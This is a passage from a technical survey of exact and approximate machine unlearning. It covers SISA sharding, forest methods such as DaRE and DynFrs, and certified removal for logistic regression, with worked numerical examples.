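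Slicing saves less training when several deletion requests fall in the same shard, because training must restart before the earliest deleted point. With many slices, the average saving for u requests is 2/((u+1)(u+2)) of the shard's training, which is a third for one request, a sixth for two and a tenth for three.

### Accuracy and speed in the experiments

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Their datasets included Purchase (shopping records in two classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), ImageNet (photographs of objects in 1,000 classes), and Mini-ImageNet (a 100-class subset of ImageNet). Each batch of deletion requests covered about 0.003% of the dataset, and the baseline was a single model retrained once per batch. They measured computation by the number of training points processed, after checking on a graphics processor that training time is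 proportional to this number.

The table's formula column combines the sharding and slicing formulas for the same number of random requests. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Training points | Average examples per class in each shard | Requests | Reported speed-up | Speed-up from the formulas | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 128,545 | 64 | 4 | 8.01 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
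| Purchase | 250,000 | 6,250 | 8 | 4.63 | 4.2 | under 2 |
| SVHN | 604,833 | 3,024 | 18 | 2.45 | 2.2 | under 2 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 64 | 39 | 1.36 | 1.4 | 19.45 (top-5) |

The formulas account for nearly all of the differences in speed-up. ImageNet gained little because its batch had 39 deletion requests across 20 shards, not because its images are hard to classify. Mini-ImageNet, which is equally difficult, had only 4 requests and an 8-fold speed-up. At the same rate of requests and number of shards, a larger dataset will always have a smaller speed-up.

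The loss of accuracy depends on the task. In the Purchase and SVHN experiments, each model had thousands of examples of every class. On ImageNet and Mini-ImageNet, each model had only about 64 per class, which is too few for a large network to learn a class from scratch, so it tends to fit the particular images in its shard. Combining 20 such models recovers only some of the loss. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the number of examples per class and found that accuracy fell as the number decreased. Even on the simple tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than 5 points.

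The loss in accuracy can be small with very few shards. *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026) reports 99.05% accuracy for two shards after deleting faulty sensor data, compared with 99.78% for a single retrained model. Without slicing, two shards can at best halve the computation needed for a deletion request.

Averaging the shard models' probabilities instead of counting their votes helps on hard tasks. On ImageNet, a single model had the right class among its five most probable answers 92.87% of the time. Splitting the data lowered this top-5 accuracy by 16.14 points on average with voting and 11.77 with averaging. For top-1 accuracy, which counts only the most probable answer, averaging recovered 1.68 points of an 18.76-point loss. On Purchase and SVHN, the choice of method made no significant difference.

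A developer could also train one model on a single shard and discard the rest of the data. Most deletion requests would then need no retraining, and processing requests one at a time would take 1/S as much computation as SISA. SISA's additional models are worth training only if they improve accuracy. On ImageNet and Mini-ImageNet, SISA was consistently more accurate than the single-shard model.

Starting from a pretrained model reduces the accuracy loss much more than improving how the models' answers are combined does. Bourtoule and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With 10 shards, each model had at most 60 examples per class, about as few as in the ImageNet experiment, but top-1 accuracy was only about 4 points below that of a single model, and top-5 accuracy less than 1 point below. The pretrained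 network already computes useful features, so a few examples are enough to learn a new class. Developers now build many systems by adapting a pretrained model, including language models with sharded adapters. However, as with least squares on pretrained features, the guarantee does not cover the data used for pretraining.

### Storage and the cost of predictions

SISA saves S × R copies of the parameters. *IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026), a variant of the method, reports about 4.5 gigabytes for a network of 11.2 million parameters with 10 shards and 10 slices, which matches 100 copies at four bytes per parameter. Bourtoule and colleagues consider the storage a minor cost. They quote cloud prices of 2.3 to 5.8 cents per gigabyte per month, compared with at least 25 cents an hour for a graphics processor. At those prices, storing the 4.5 gigabytes would cost at most 26 cents a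 month. Many developers save copies during training anyway.

Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023) left out slicing when they applied SISA to language models in *FairSISA*, arguing that saving a copy of the model for each slice would take too much storage. That argument is unconvincing for the models they used. One of them, BERT, has about 110 million parameters, so seven shards with ten slices each would need about 31 gigabytes, which costs less than two dollars a month to store. For a model with 7 billion parameters, twenty shards with 50 slices each would take about 14 terabytes, at $300 to $800 a month. That is a real expense, but small compared with the cost of training twenty such models.

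A stronger objection, which the formulas leave out, is that every prediction runs through all S models. With 20 shards, each prediction takes 20 times the computation of a single model of the same size. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025) avoids this with SISA++, which averages the parameters of the shard models to form one model. SISA++ preserved performance after deletion better than ordinary SISA in recognising emotions and detecting depression from speech. The averaging uses only the parameters of the isolated models, so it does not affect the guarantee.

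The developer also has to choose SISA before training. *To forget is to preserve* (2026), a paper on medical image segmentation, notes that adding SISA to an existing model is not practical.

### Rare classes and fairness between groups

Splitting the data affects rare classes most. Suppose a class has 10 examples and there are 20 shards. Each shard has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of containing none of them, so on average 12 of the 20 models train without any example of the class and can't learn to predict it. The class can hardly ever win a majority, however good the other eight models are. Koch and Soll (2023) conclude in *No Matter How You Slice It* that SISA hurts performance on minority classes.

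The evidence on how sharding affects fairness between groups of people is mixed. Kadhe and colleagues trained three language models to recognise toxic posts, using about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. They compared error rates on posts that mention religion or race with those on posts that do not, using equalized odds, a measure that is best when both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. As the number of shards rose from one to seven, accuracy fell but the fairness gap showed no clear trend. The gap was sometimes larger than for a single model, for example when BERT was trained on three shards and the posts were compared by mention of religion.

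Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, found no clear effect of sharding on fairness. They trained small networks on three tables of personal records, used to predict income, response to a bank's marketing and criminal reoffending. With 5 to 20 shards, some fairness measures improved and others got worse, depending on the dataset and the group. Deleting up to 20% of the records at random made little difference. The two studies show that sharding's effect on fairness is hard to predict for a given dataset, so a developer has to measure it. They don't show that sharding generally makes models less fair.

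Kadhe and colleagues also propose a repair that leaves the models unchanged. It randomly changes some predicted labels, with probabilities chosen for each group to make the error rates match while losing as little accuracy as possible. Applying this to each model before the vote generally gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness, and applying it after the vote generally gave the worst. A third version sets a separate probability for every combination of votes and group. It is optimal in theory, but it needs 2^(S+1) probabilities for S shards, which is 256 for seven shards and more than two million for twenty. Because the error rates are estimated from labelled examples, a developer who wants exact deletion should use examples that nobody can withdraw.

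Deletion requests may also come mainly from one group. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* shows that accuracy for that group then falls. This happens even with full retraining, because fewer of the group's examples remain in the training data.

### Requests that depend on the published model

SISA's guarantee assumes that people's deletion requests don't depend on the random choices made in building the model, including which points go to which shard. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* constructs a case in which the guarantee fails even though the public sees only the combined predictions.

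The training set contains two copies of every example, and the developer splits it at random into three shards. Each model is a lookup table that returns the right label for the examples in its shard and a blank for all others. A majority vote is right when the two copies of an example are in different shards, which happens for two thirds of the examples. An attacker asks to delete every example that the system labels correctly. Each remaining pair is in a single shard, so the vote is wrong on all of them. Retraining from scratch would split the data again and label about two thirds of the remaining examples correctly. The updated system is therefore easy to tell apart from a retrained one, and the paper proves that no useful (ε, δ)-style bound holds for SISA in general.

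A more realistic test used image classifiers on three datasets, with two or six shards and public models. Networks are often overconfident on the examples they trained on, so the attacker guessed that each point belonged to the shard whose model gave its correct label the highest probability. The attacker then deleted all points that appeared to be in the first half of the shards. With full retraining, the models of those shards would by symmetry be less accurate than the others half of the time, but with SISA the frequency differed measurably from one half.

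The proposed remedy is to hide the random choices with differential privacy. Unlike ordinary private training, this protects the assignment to shards and not the data. It has two parts:

- The developer builds each shard independently by including every point with probability 1/S. A point then lies in one shard on average but can lie in several or in none. With 20 shards, about 36% of the points are in none, so the system trains without them.
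- The developer adds randomness to the combined predictions. Each prediction uses up part of a privacy budget, and when the budget runs out the developer must retrain everything.

With a total ε of 0.5, an ε of 0.01 per prediction and δ of one in a million, the paper's formula allows only 22 predictions before a full retraining. A smaller ε per prediction allows more predictions but requires more noise, and the models' votes can outweigh that noise only if there are very many models. The authors acknowledge that their theorems do not give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. Adding modest noise to the gradients during training was enough to defeat their own attack on all three datasets, with a modest loss of accuracy, but a different attack might still succeed.

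How much this weakness matters depends on who makes the deletion requests. Most people who withdraw their data do not know which shard holds it and are not trying to find out. But the problem does not require bad intent. If many people withdraw because a model reveals something about them, their requests depend on that model, as an attacker's would.

### Comparing the model before and after deletion

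Anyone who can query a system before and after a deletion may work out whose record disappeared. The attack on small least-squares models in the first section did so almost perfectly. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) ran a similar attack on SISA, with five shards and averaged predictions, using data about the places that Instagram users in New York visited. The attack worked less well than on a single model retrained from scratch, probably because a deletion changes only one of the five models and averaging reduces its effect on the prediction.

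This protection depends on publishing only the combined answer. If the outputs of the separate models are public, an observer can see which one changed and learn which shard held the record. Each point also makes up a larger share of its model's training data than it would in a single model (five times larger with five shards), so removing it is likely to change that model more. Sharding reduces this kind of leakage as a side effect but does not guarantee protection against it.

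### Putting likely deletions together

If a developer can predict which people are more likely to ask for deletion, it can put their data in a few shards. For example, if all requests come from a known tenth of the data, and that tenth fills two of 20 equal shards, a batch of 8 requests requires retraining on at most 10% of the data instead of 34%. The developer can also put the data most likely to be deleted in the last slices, so that only the last stages of training need repeating.

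Bourtoule and colleagues tested a less extreme case on SVHN, with hypothetical users in three countries. One country held 10% of the data, but its users were five to ten times as likely to withdraw as the others, so they made about half of the deletion requests. The algorithm sorts the points by their probability of deletion and fills each shard until its expected number of requests reaches a limit, so shards of high-risk points are small. This produced 19 shards and an accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for uniform shards.

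They report that this also reduces the number of points to retrain, but the rule itself cannot have that effect. If all S shards are equally likely to receive a request, one request requires retraining on N/S points on average, whatever the individual shard sizes. Uniform shards therefore give the same average, both for single requests and for batches. Any saving must come mainly from having more shards than the uniform split. Keeping the shards equal in size and concentrating the requests in a few of them works better. If the high-risk country fills two of 20 equal shards, a batch of 8 requests requires retraining on about 27% of the data, instead of 34% when requests are spread evenly.

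This is a small gain, and grouping might make the model less fair. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that people from groups a model treats badly may be more likely to withdraw their data, so grouping likely deletions would put those groups in shards of their own. But when Zhang and colleagues simulated the extreme case by deleting half of all records from one group, such as women or men, SISA with that group concentrated in a few shards came closest to equal rates of favourable predictions in nine of ten comparisons. They assumed the developer knew in advance which group would leave.

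A random split puts examples of every common class in every shard, so removing a whole common class means retraining the models for all the shards. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops a series of SISA variants for this task.

### Letting shards share information

Isolation causes the accuracy loss, so several designs relax it. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) connects the shards in a graph and also trains each model on the shards connected to its own. This improves accuracy but makes deletion require more computation. If every model uses its own shard and d others, a deletion affects d + 1 models on average, and each retrains on d + 1 shards. Deletion then takes (d + 1)² times as much computation as with isolated shards, so even one extra shard per model quadruples it. SAFE keeps the computation manageable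 by training only small additions to a large pretrained network.

IDSISA, the 2026 variant by S K and colleagues, shares predictions between shards instead of data. It first trains a preliminary model on all the data for three epochs to estimate how much each point influences the model. It then groups similar and influential points, so that a typical deletion request affects fewer of its 10 shards. When a shard needs retraining, its model learns from both the true labels and the averaged predictions of the models that the request did not affect.

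The measured benefit is in accuracy. Deletion took between 6.7% less and 6.4% more time than with SISA, depending on the network. On CIFAR-10, one deletion request took 81 minutes, longer than the initial training of all ten shard models, which took 60. S K and colleagues report a speed-up of 5.9 to 7.4 times, but this is relative to a full retraining that took 8 to 10 hours.

Sharing also weakens the guarantee. If model B learned from the predictions of model A, and someone later deletes a point from A's shard, then B and every model that learned from B must also be retrained. S K and colleagues prove that retraining this chain keeps the deleted point out of the computation. They call this exact, but they do not claim that the result has the same distribution as a model retrained from scratch. The preliminary model that determined the shards had also trained on the deleted point, and without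 that point some of the remaining points might have gone to different shards.

### Graphs and recommendations

Randomly splitting some kinds of data destroys much of what a model should learn. In a social network, the links between people often matter more than the facts about each person. If people are divided at random among S shards, a link survives only if both people fall in the same shard, which has probability 1/S. With 20 shards, 95% of the links are lost.

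GraphEraser, a system from 2022, therefore splits the graph along its communities. One of its two methods repeatedly moves each node to the community most common among its neighbours. Real communities vary greatly in size, and a very large shard would make many deletions slow, so GraphEraser limits the size of each shard and moves nodes that do not fit to their next-best community. The other method applies the same limit to clusters of nodes with similar features and connections.

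Recommender systems, which train on interactions such as ratings or purchases, have a related problem. A person with 20 ratings has, on average, only one in each of 20 random shards, so no model learns much about that person's taste. Deletion also requires more retraining, because a user who withdraws takes all 20 ratings with them. By the formula with K = 20, one withdrawal affects about 13 shards, or 64% of the data. RecEraser, also from 2022, forms balanced shards from similar users, similar items or similar interactions. If the developer splits by users, each person's data are in one shard, and only that shard needs retraining after a withdrawal.

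Both systems also learn how much weight to give each shard's model, because the models are no longer interchangeable. These weights depend on the training data, so the developer has to learn them again after a deletion. Exact deletion would also require dividing the data into shards again without the deleted records, which could move many other records and require retraining several shards' models. S K and colleagues describe how clustering the data with differential privacy could limit this problem in their own system by giving the deleted points only a small, bounded influence on the choice of shards, but they did not include this in their experiments.

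## Random forests that rebuild only the branches a deletion affects

When a point is deleted, SISA retrains the model for that point's shard, either entirely or from a later stage. Decision trees allow smaller updates, because each training point belongs to only one branch at each level of a tree. If the developer saves the right counts, most deletions change only a few numbers along one path.

### Decision trees and random forests

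A decision tree puts an example through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf. Each test checks one attribute against a threshold, such as whether a patient is at most 40 years old, and sends the example left or right. The prediction is the share of positive examples among the training points that reached the same leaf.

Training starts with all the data at the root, or top node. The algorithm scores possible tests, or splits, by how well they separate the classes, applies the best one and repeats this on each side. It stops splitting a node when the node holds only one class or the tree has reached its maximum depth. A common score is the Gini index. For two classes, the impurity of a branch is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive points in it. The split's score is the average impurity of its two branches, weighted by the number of points in each. A lower score is better, and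 0 means that the split separates the classes perfectly.

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. To make the trees differ, the training algorithm chooses each node's split from a random subset of the attributes, and most versions also train each tree on a random sample of the data.

Deleting a training point changes the split scores at every node it passed through. If a different split now scores best at one of those nodes, the algorithm must rebuild everything below that node, because the new split sends some points to different branches. If the best split changes at the root, the algorithm must rebuild the whole tree.

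### How a DaRE forest deletes a point

Brophy and Lowd (2021), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, designed a forest called DaRE (data removal-enabled) that makes such rebuilds rarer and smaller. Each node stores its number of points and of positive points, along with the same two counts for the left branch of each candidate split. The algorithm can recompute all the split scores from these counts without reading the data. Each leaf keeps a list of its training points so that the algorithm can collect them for a rebuild.

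A numerical attribute can have a threshold between any two neighbouring values, which is far too many to keep counts for. DaRE therefore samples k thresholds per attribute, usually 5 to 25. It samples only from thresholds between neighbouring values with opposite labels, because the best threshold is always one of these.

DaRE can also fill the top layers of each tree with random nodes, whose attributes and thresholds are chosen without using the labels. A random node needs rebuilding only if a deletion empties one of its branches. The top layers are the best place for random nodes because nodes there hold the most points and take the longest to rebuild.

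As an example, a small tree predicts whether patients will miss an appointment. Its training data covers 20 patients, 10 of whom missed theirs, and the training algorithm compared two splits at each node. Two of the patients, Ana and Ben, are both under 40, live 8 km from the clinic and missed their appointments. Ana had three earlier appointments and waited 10 days for this one, whereas Ben had none and waited 3 days.

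| Node | Split considered | Missed, left branch | Missed, right branch | Score | Score without Ana | Score without Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Age at most 40 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.420 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Root | Lives within 5 km | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.480 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Age at most 40 | At most one earlier appointment | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| Age at most 40 | Waited at most 5 days | 1 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 0.305 | 0.333 | 0.190 |

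The algorithm deletes Ana without reading any other patient's data. It subtracts her from the counts at the root and recomputes both scores. Age still scores best, so the algorithm follows her path to the left. There, the number of earlier appointments still scores best, and the path ends in the leaf with six patients. The algorithm removes her from the leaf's list, and the leaf's prediction changes from 3/6 to 2/5.

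If Ben asks for deletion instead, the root again keeps its split, but at the next node a split by waiting time now scores better than the existing one. The algorithm collects the nine remaining patients from the leaves below, splits them by waiting time and builds new branches. The half of the tree for patients over 40 does not change. In a forest, the algorithm does this in every tree.

### Is the deletion exact?

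Brophy and Lowd prove that the updated forest has the same distribution as one retrained without the deleted data. Since the algorithm recomputes the scores from correct counts, the proof only has to show that the sampled thresholds have the same distribution as after retraining. If a deletion makes a sampled threshold invalid, the node draws a replacement at random from the valid thresholds it has not sampled.

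Suppose a node has four valid thresholds and samples two, so each of the six possible pairs has probability 1/6. If a deletion invalidates one threshold, three pairs remain, and each should have probability 1/3. The node can end up with a given pair in two ways. It may have drawn that pair originally (1/6), or it may have drawn one threshold of the pair alongside the invalid one and then picked the pair's other threshold as the replacement (2 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/6). These add up to the required 1/3.

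The proof assumes that deletions only remove valid thresholds, but they can also create them. Suppose two patients who waited 3 and 5 days missed their appointments, and the next patient, who waited 8 days, did not. The valid threshold is 6.5, the midpoint of 5 and 8. Deleting the patient who waited 5 days replaces it with 5.5, the midpoint of 3 and 8. A node that had not sampled 6.5 never samples 5.5, although a retrained node might. The discrepancy is small at large nodes, which sample only a tiny share of their valid thresholds, and it disappears where a node samples all of them. Moving a sampled threshold from 6.5 to 5.5 would fix this case.

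The number of trees, their depth and k also depend on the deleted points, because Brophy and Lowd chose them by cross-validation on the training data.

### Speed and accuracy on 14 datasets

Brophy and Lowd tested DaRE on 13 real datasets and one synthetic one. Each has two classes and between 14,635 and 11 million points. They define speed-up as the number of deletions DaRE completes in the time one full retraining takes. This measure excludes the original training time, so the number of requests does not limit the speed-up, unlike in the k-means experiments.

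They chose the number of random layers based on how much cross-validation performance they were willing to lose, measured by accuracy, or by a ranking score on datasets where positive cases were rare. The table gives the geometric mean over the datasets, so that a few very large speed-ups don't dominate, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Performance that may be lost | Speed-up, random deletions | Speed-up, worst-of-1000 deletions |
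|---|---|---|
| None (no random layers) | 257 (6 to 12,232) | 52 (5 to 626) |
| 0.1 points | 366 (10 to 9,735) | 79 (8 to 1,106) |
| 0.25 points | 494 (13 to 17,044) | 102 (8 to 961) |
| 0.5 points | 681 (68 to 22,011) | 139 (33 to 950) |
| 1 point | 1,272 (145 to 35,856) | 263 (47 to 1,476) |

Without random layers, DaRE predicted about as well as the forest in scikit-learn, a standard software library, and clearly better on four datasets, so sampling thresholds reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Random layers reduced it slightly. On data from a bank's marketing calls, making the top ten layers random raised the test error by only 0.35 points, because DaRE still optimized the splits in the layers below. Fully random trees are much less accurate. On Higgs, which contains 11 million simulated particle collisions, their accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 74.4% for DaRE.

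The largest practical gain was also on the Higgs data, where retraining took 1.3 hours. With three random layers, DaRE made more than 17,000 deletions in that time, or one every 0.283 seconds, and the test error rose by 0.5 points.

For the worst-of-1000 test, Brophy and Lowd drew 1,000 random training points before each deletion and deleted the one that would force the most rebuilding. This made DaRE about five times slower, but still much faster than retraining. The extra rebuilding happened mostly deep in the trees, where nodes hold few points and removing one can change the best split. This test measures only speed. The proof of exactness does not cover requests that depend on the trained forest, as these do.

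The baseline could also be faster. Branches that never held the deleted point stay valid as long as the splits above them do not change, so a developer could skip them even without saved counts. Brophy and Lowd calculate that this would speed up retraining by a factor of at most the depth of the trees, which was 10 to 20 in their experiments, and that the speedup would be smaller in practice.

Training took only between 6 seconds and about 12 minutes on 13 of the 14 datasets, so a developer who can collect requests for a day could retrain overnight. DaRE is most useful for very large datasets or when deletions must take effect immediately.

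### Memory as a third cost

DaRE deletes data quickly with little loss of accuracy, but it needs a lot of memory. For each candidate split, a node stores eight numbers besides the threshold. Two are counts for the left branch, and the other six show whether the threshold is still valid. On Higgs, with 5 attributes per node and 10 thresholds per attribute, this comes to 400 numbers per node. A node in an ordinary tree stores only the chosen attribute, the threshold and links to the two branches.

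The Higgs forest took up 44 gigabytes, 39 of them for these counts, compared with 1.3 gigabytes for the scikit-learn forest. Across all the datasets, DaRE's forests were 10 to 113 times larger. Brophy and Lowd argue that a fair comparison includes the training data, because both methods must keep it to rebuild anything. With the data included, DaRE needs 6 to 26 times as much memory.

Memory also limits k, the number of thresholds per attribute. On Higgs, forests with k of 25 or more did not fit in the test machine's 70 gigabytes of memory. A few random layers at the top save little memory, because most of the nodes are near the bottom. SISA's saved models can stay on disk until they are needed for a deletion, but DaRE's counts need to be in fast memory because DaRE has to update them on every request.

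### HedgeCut: preparing the rebuild in advance

*HedgeCut* (2021) describes a forest that prepares for deletions during training. It identifies the splits that will stay the best after any deletions up to a fixed number of points. For each split that might change, it trains an alternative subtree, and the system switches to that subtree if a deletion makes it better. On five datasets, a deletion took around 100 microseconds, and accuracy was similar to that of an ordinary random forest. The system does not need to keep the training data.

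However, the method can delete only about 0.1% of the data, so a developer with a million customers would have to retrain after 1,000 withdrawals. Preparing for more deletions would require more alternative subtrees, because fewer splits would be certain to survive.

Mercuri and colleagues rate HedgeCut's results as about as strong as DaRE's. Wang, Shen and colleagues later got much worse results from HedgeCut in *DYNFRS* (2024). On seven datasets, it took between 1 and 33 seconds per deletion, at least 10,000 times longer than its developers reported, and its scores were 0.7 to 2.5 points below DaRE's. On two larger datasets they could not train it because it used more than 256 gigabytes of memory. They attribute that failure to the implementation, which may also have affected the timings.

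### DynFrs: each point in a fraction of the trees

Every tree in a DaRE forest trains on all the data, so every deletion affects every tree. In DynFrs, the system that Wang and colleagues built, each point goes to a random fraction q of the T trees. A tree then holds about q × n of the n points. They calculate the speed-up from this change alone as follows:

- A deleted point lies in q × T trees.
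- Retraining each of them means processing about q × n points.
- The total is q × T × q × n = q² × T × n points.
- Retraining a forest in which every tree uses all the data means processing T × n points.

The speed-up is therefore 1/q², or 100 for q = 0.1 and 25 for q = 0.2, but it depends on the baseline. Retraining the smaller DynFrs forest from scratch would take only q × T × n, and the speed-up over that is 1/q, or 10 for q = 0.1. The other factor of 10 comes from training on less data. Deletion stays exact because the trees for each point are chosen independently of all the other points.

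As in DaRE, saved counts limit rebuilding to parts of a tree. Each node draws its thresholds uniformly between an attribute's smallest and largest values, and redraws them only if a deletion changes that range.

DynFrs also postpones rebuilding. If a deletion changes the best split at a node, the system discards the branches below it and marks the node as unfinished. Later deletions that reach the node stop there. When a prediction reaches the node, the system chooses a split, marks the two new branches as unfinished and continues down the one that the prediction follows. Ginart and colleagues list this kind of laziness among their design principles. Since the system discards the old branches at once, the deleted point cannot affect any prediction in the meantime.

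Postponing the work slows predictions. In a test on Higgs with 25 processor threads, the system handled a million changes to the data mixed with a million predictions. Deletions took 0.12 milliseconds on average and predictions 1.2 milliseconds, but the slowest prediction took about a second. With only 10,000 changes among the million predictions, predictions took 0.07 milliseconds on average.

Even without postponement, DynFrs achieved speed-ups 22 to 523 times those of DaRE on nine datasets. Where rebuilding takes most of the time, subsampling with q = 0.1 could account for a factor of about 100 in this difference. DynFrs also used less memory than DaRE on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly less, as on Higgs, where it needed 58 gigabytes and DaRE needed 61.

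Wang and colleagues also timed DaRE on batches of requests. On the synthetic dataset, deleting 800 of 800,000 points took about three hours, while training a new forest took 22 minutes. DaRE's times grew in proportion to the batch size, which suggests that it processed the points one by one. Brophy and Lowd describe a batch version that rebuilds each node at most once, which would presumably be faster.

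### Why less data per tree does little harm

With q = 0.2, DynFrs had the best score on six of the nine datasets, including one tie. With q = 0.1, its score stayed within about half a point of the scikit-learn forest's. By contrast, sharding lowered neural networks' scores by up to 19 points.

Part of the explanation lies in how forests work. Single trees have a high variance, meaning that they change a lot when the training data change. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) traces much of this to the splits, which depend strongly on the particular sample. Averaging removes the variation that the trees do not share. If each tree's predictions have variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of T trees has variance

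ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/T.

With 100 or more trees the last term is tiny, so nearly all the variance is ρσ². Training the trees on different points makes them less alike, which lowers ρ, but each tree is less reliable because it sees less data, which raises σ². If ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and σ² rises from 1 to 1.2, the variance of a 100-tree forest falls from 0.505 to about 0.43.

Individual trees also lose little accuracy when trained on less data. Each level of a balanced tree halves the number of points per node, so a tree with a tenth of the data is only about three levels shallower. The attributes in these tables, such as age or account balance, are already informative, whereas a neural network needs many examples to learn useful features from raw images.

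The difference between the datasets probably matters as much as the difference between the models. All nine datasets had only two classes, and even the smallest, with 9,864 online shoppers, gives each tree about 150 examples of the rarer class at q = 0.1. SISA lost the most accuracy when its shards held few examples of each class.

Forests seem to have the same weakness when there are many classes. On a dataset of 15,000 examples of letters of the alphabet, q = 0.1 would leave each tree about 58 examples per letter. Wang and colleagues recommend q = 0.5 for such tasks, which reduces the speed-up from subsampling to a factor of 4. Even with two classes, accuracy dropped sharply on both datasets they examined when q fell below 0.1.

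Averaging trees trained on subsamples can raise or lower accuracy, depending on tree size. *When does Subagging Work?* (2024) compares a single tree trained on 100 points with an average of 50 trees, each trained on half of the points. With at most three splits per tree, the average had less than half the squared error of the single tree, but an average of large trees did worse than one tree of the best size. Developers therefore have to choose q and tree size together.

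### Boosted trees

Gradient boosting, the main alternative to random forests for tabular data, trains its trees one after another, each correcting the remaining errors of the trees before it. Deleting a point can change the first tree, which changes the errors on all the other points and therefore what every later tree learns. Giving each point to only some of the trees does not limit its influence to those trees, because later trees depend on earlier ones, just as later steps of SGD depend on earlier steps.

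Most deletion methods for boosted trees are therefore approximate. Wang and colleagues tested OnlineBoosting, a 2023 method that updates the saved scores and leaf values and changes the trees where necessary. On the Higgs dataset, deleting one point took 74 seconds, only about six times faster than retraining. Deleting 100 points together took 145 seconds, so the method suits batches much better than single requests, but deleting 1% of the data took about as long as retraining.

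*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) adds and deletes data in place and rebuilds a branch only if its best split changes. To make rebuilding rarer, it considers only a random fraction α of the possible splits. The nearest other candidate is then about 1/α positions from the best split on average (about ten when α = 0.1), so more data has to change before that candidate becomes the best split. The method can also keep a split that is slightly worse than the best one, which avoids more rebuilding but reduces accuracy somewhat. *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026) studies deletion from XGBoost, a widely used boosting system, when it is trained to detect attacks on computer networks.

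### Looser guarantees for trees

Some recent methods for forests also give up exactness. Zhang and Ting (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forest via Method of Images*, explain why the gradient methods used for neural networks do not carry over directly. A tree picks its attributes and thresholds from discrete options, so its predictions jump instead of changing smoothly. *FUTURE* (2025) avoids this problem by treating the thresholds as trainable parameters, then adjusts the whole forest to remove the unwanted points while preserving its performance on the rest. The result only approximates a retrained forest.

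*Fully-Dynamic Decision Trees* (2022) presents an algorithm that guarantees that, after any sequence of insertions and deletions, the split at every node scores within a small margin ε of the best available. Changing a small share of a node's points can change the scores only slightly, so the algorithm can wait until enough changes have accumulated before it rebuilds a branch. The average work per change grows only slowly with the size of the dataset. The tree stays accurate, but the method does not meet the definition of exact deletion, because a split that a deleted point helped to select can stay in place as long as it is nearly the best.

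## Linear models corrected with one update and added noise

The approximate methods for trees keep a forest accurate after a deletion, but accuracy does not show that the deleted point's influence is gone. Some methods for linear models have a proven bound on how much of that influence remains. They correct the trained model with a single update and use random noise to hide the small error that the update leaves.

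A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and predicts from the sum. Logistic regression, the main example in this section, turns the sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, train the model by finding the weights w that minimise

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖² + b·w.

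The first term is the usual loss over the n training points. The second is regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero with strength λ. The third, which is unusual, contains a vector b of random numbers that the developer draws once before training, from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and keeps secret.

To delete a point, the developer needs the weights that minimise the same loss without it. At the old weights, the gradient of the full loss is zero, so the gradient of the remaining loss is −Δ, where Δ is the deleted point's loss gradient plus λw. The developer then takes one step of Newton's method, a standard way to find where a gradient becomes zero:

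new w = old w + H⁻¹Δ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data, and it measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. In least-squares regression, H is the same for all weights, so one step reaches the retrained weights exactly and no noise is needed. In logistic regression, H depends on the weights, so the step slightly misses the retrained weights and leaves a small gradient.

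Even a tiny error in the updated weights can reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a regression in which each training example is the only one to use a particular feature. Retraining without an example sets its feature's weight to exactly zero. If an update leaves that weight at 0.001 instead, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the weight knows that the example was used in training.

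The random vector b hides this error. If the step leaves a gradient u, the new weights are exactly what retraining would have produced if the developer had drawn b − u instead of b. An observer who does not know b cannot rule this out, and if u is small compared with s, the two draws are about equally likely. This gives the (ε, δ) guarantee for approximate deletion, which is that for any set of outcomes, P(updated model) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model) + δ, and vice versa. The guarantee holds if the length of u is at most s·ε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

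Leftover gradients add up over successive deletions, so the algorithm keeps a running total of upper bounds on them. When the total exceeds this limit, the algorithm retrains from scratch on the remaining data with a new b and resets the total. Without retraining, the model might stay accurate, but the guarantee would no longer hold for the chosen ε and δ.

### One deletion in numbers

Suppose a training set has 1,000 points, 740 positive and 260 negative, with a single feature that always equals 1. The developer sets λ = 0.01 and s = 1 and draws b = −1.0586. The gradient at weight w is 1,000p − 740 + 10w + b, where p is the predicted probability of a positive. At w = 1, p is 0.7311 and the gradient is 731.06 − 740 + 10 − 1.06 = 0, so the trained weight is 1.

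One of the 260 negative points now has to go:

- Δ is 0.7311 from the point's loss plus 0.01 from the regularisation, or 0.7411.
- H is 999 × 0.7311 × 0.2689 + 9.99, or 206.4.
- The new weight is 1 + 0.7411/206.4 = 1.003590.

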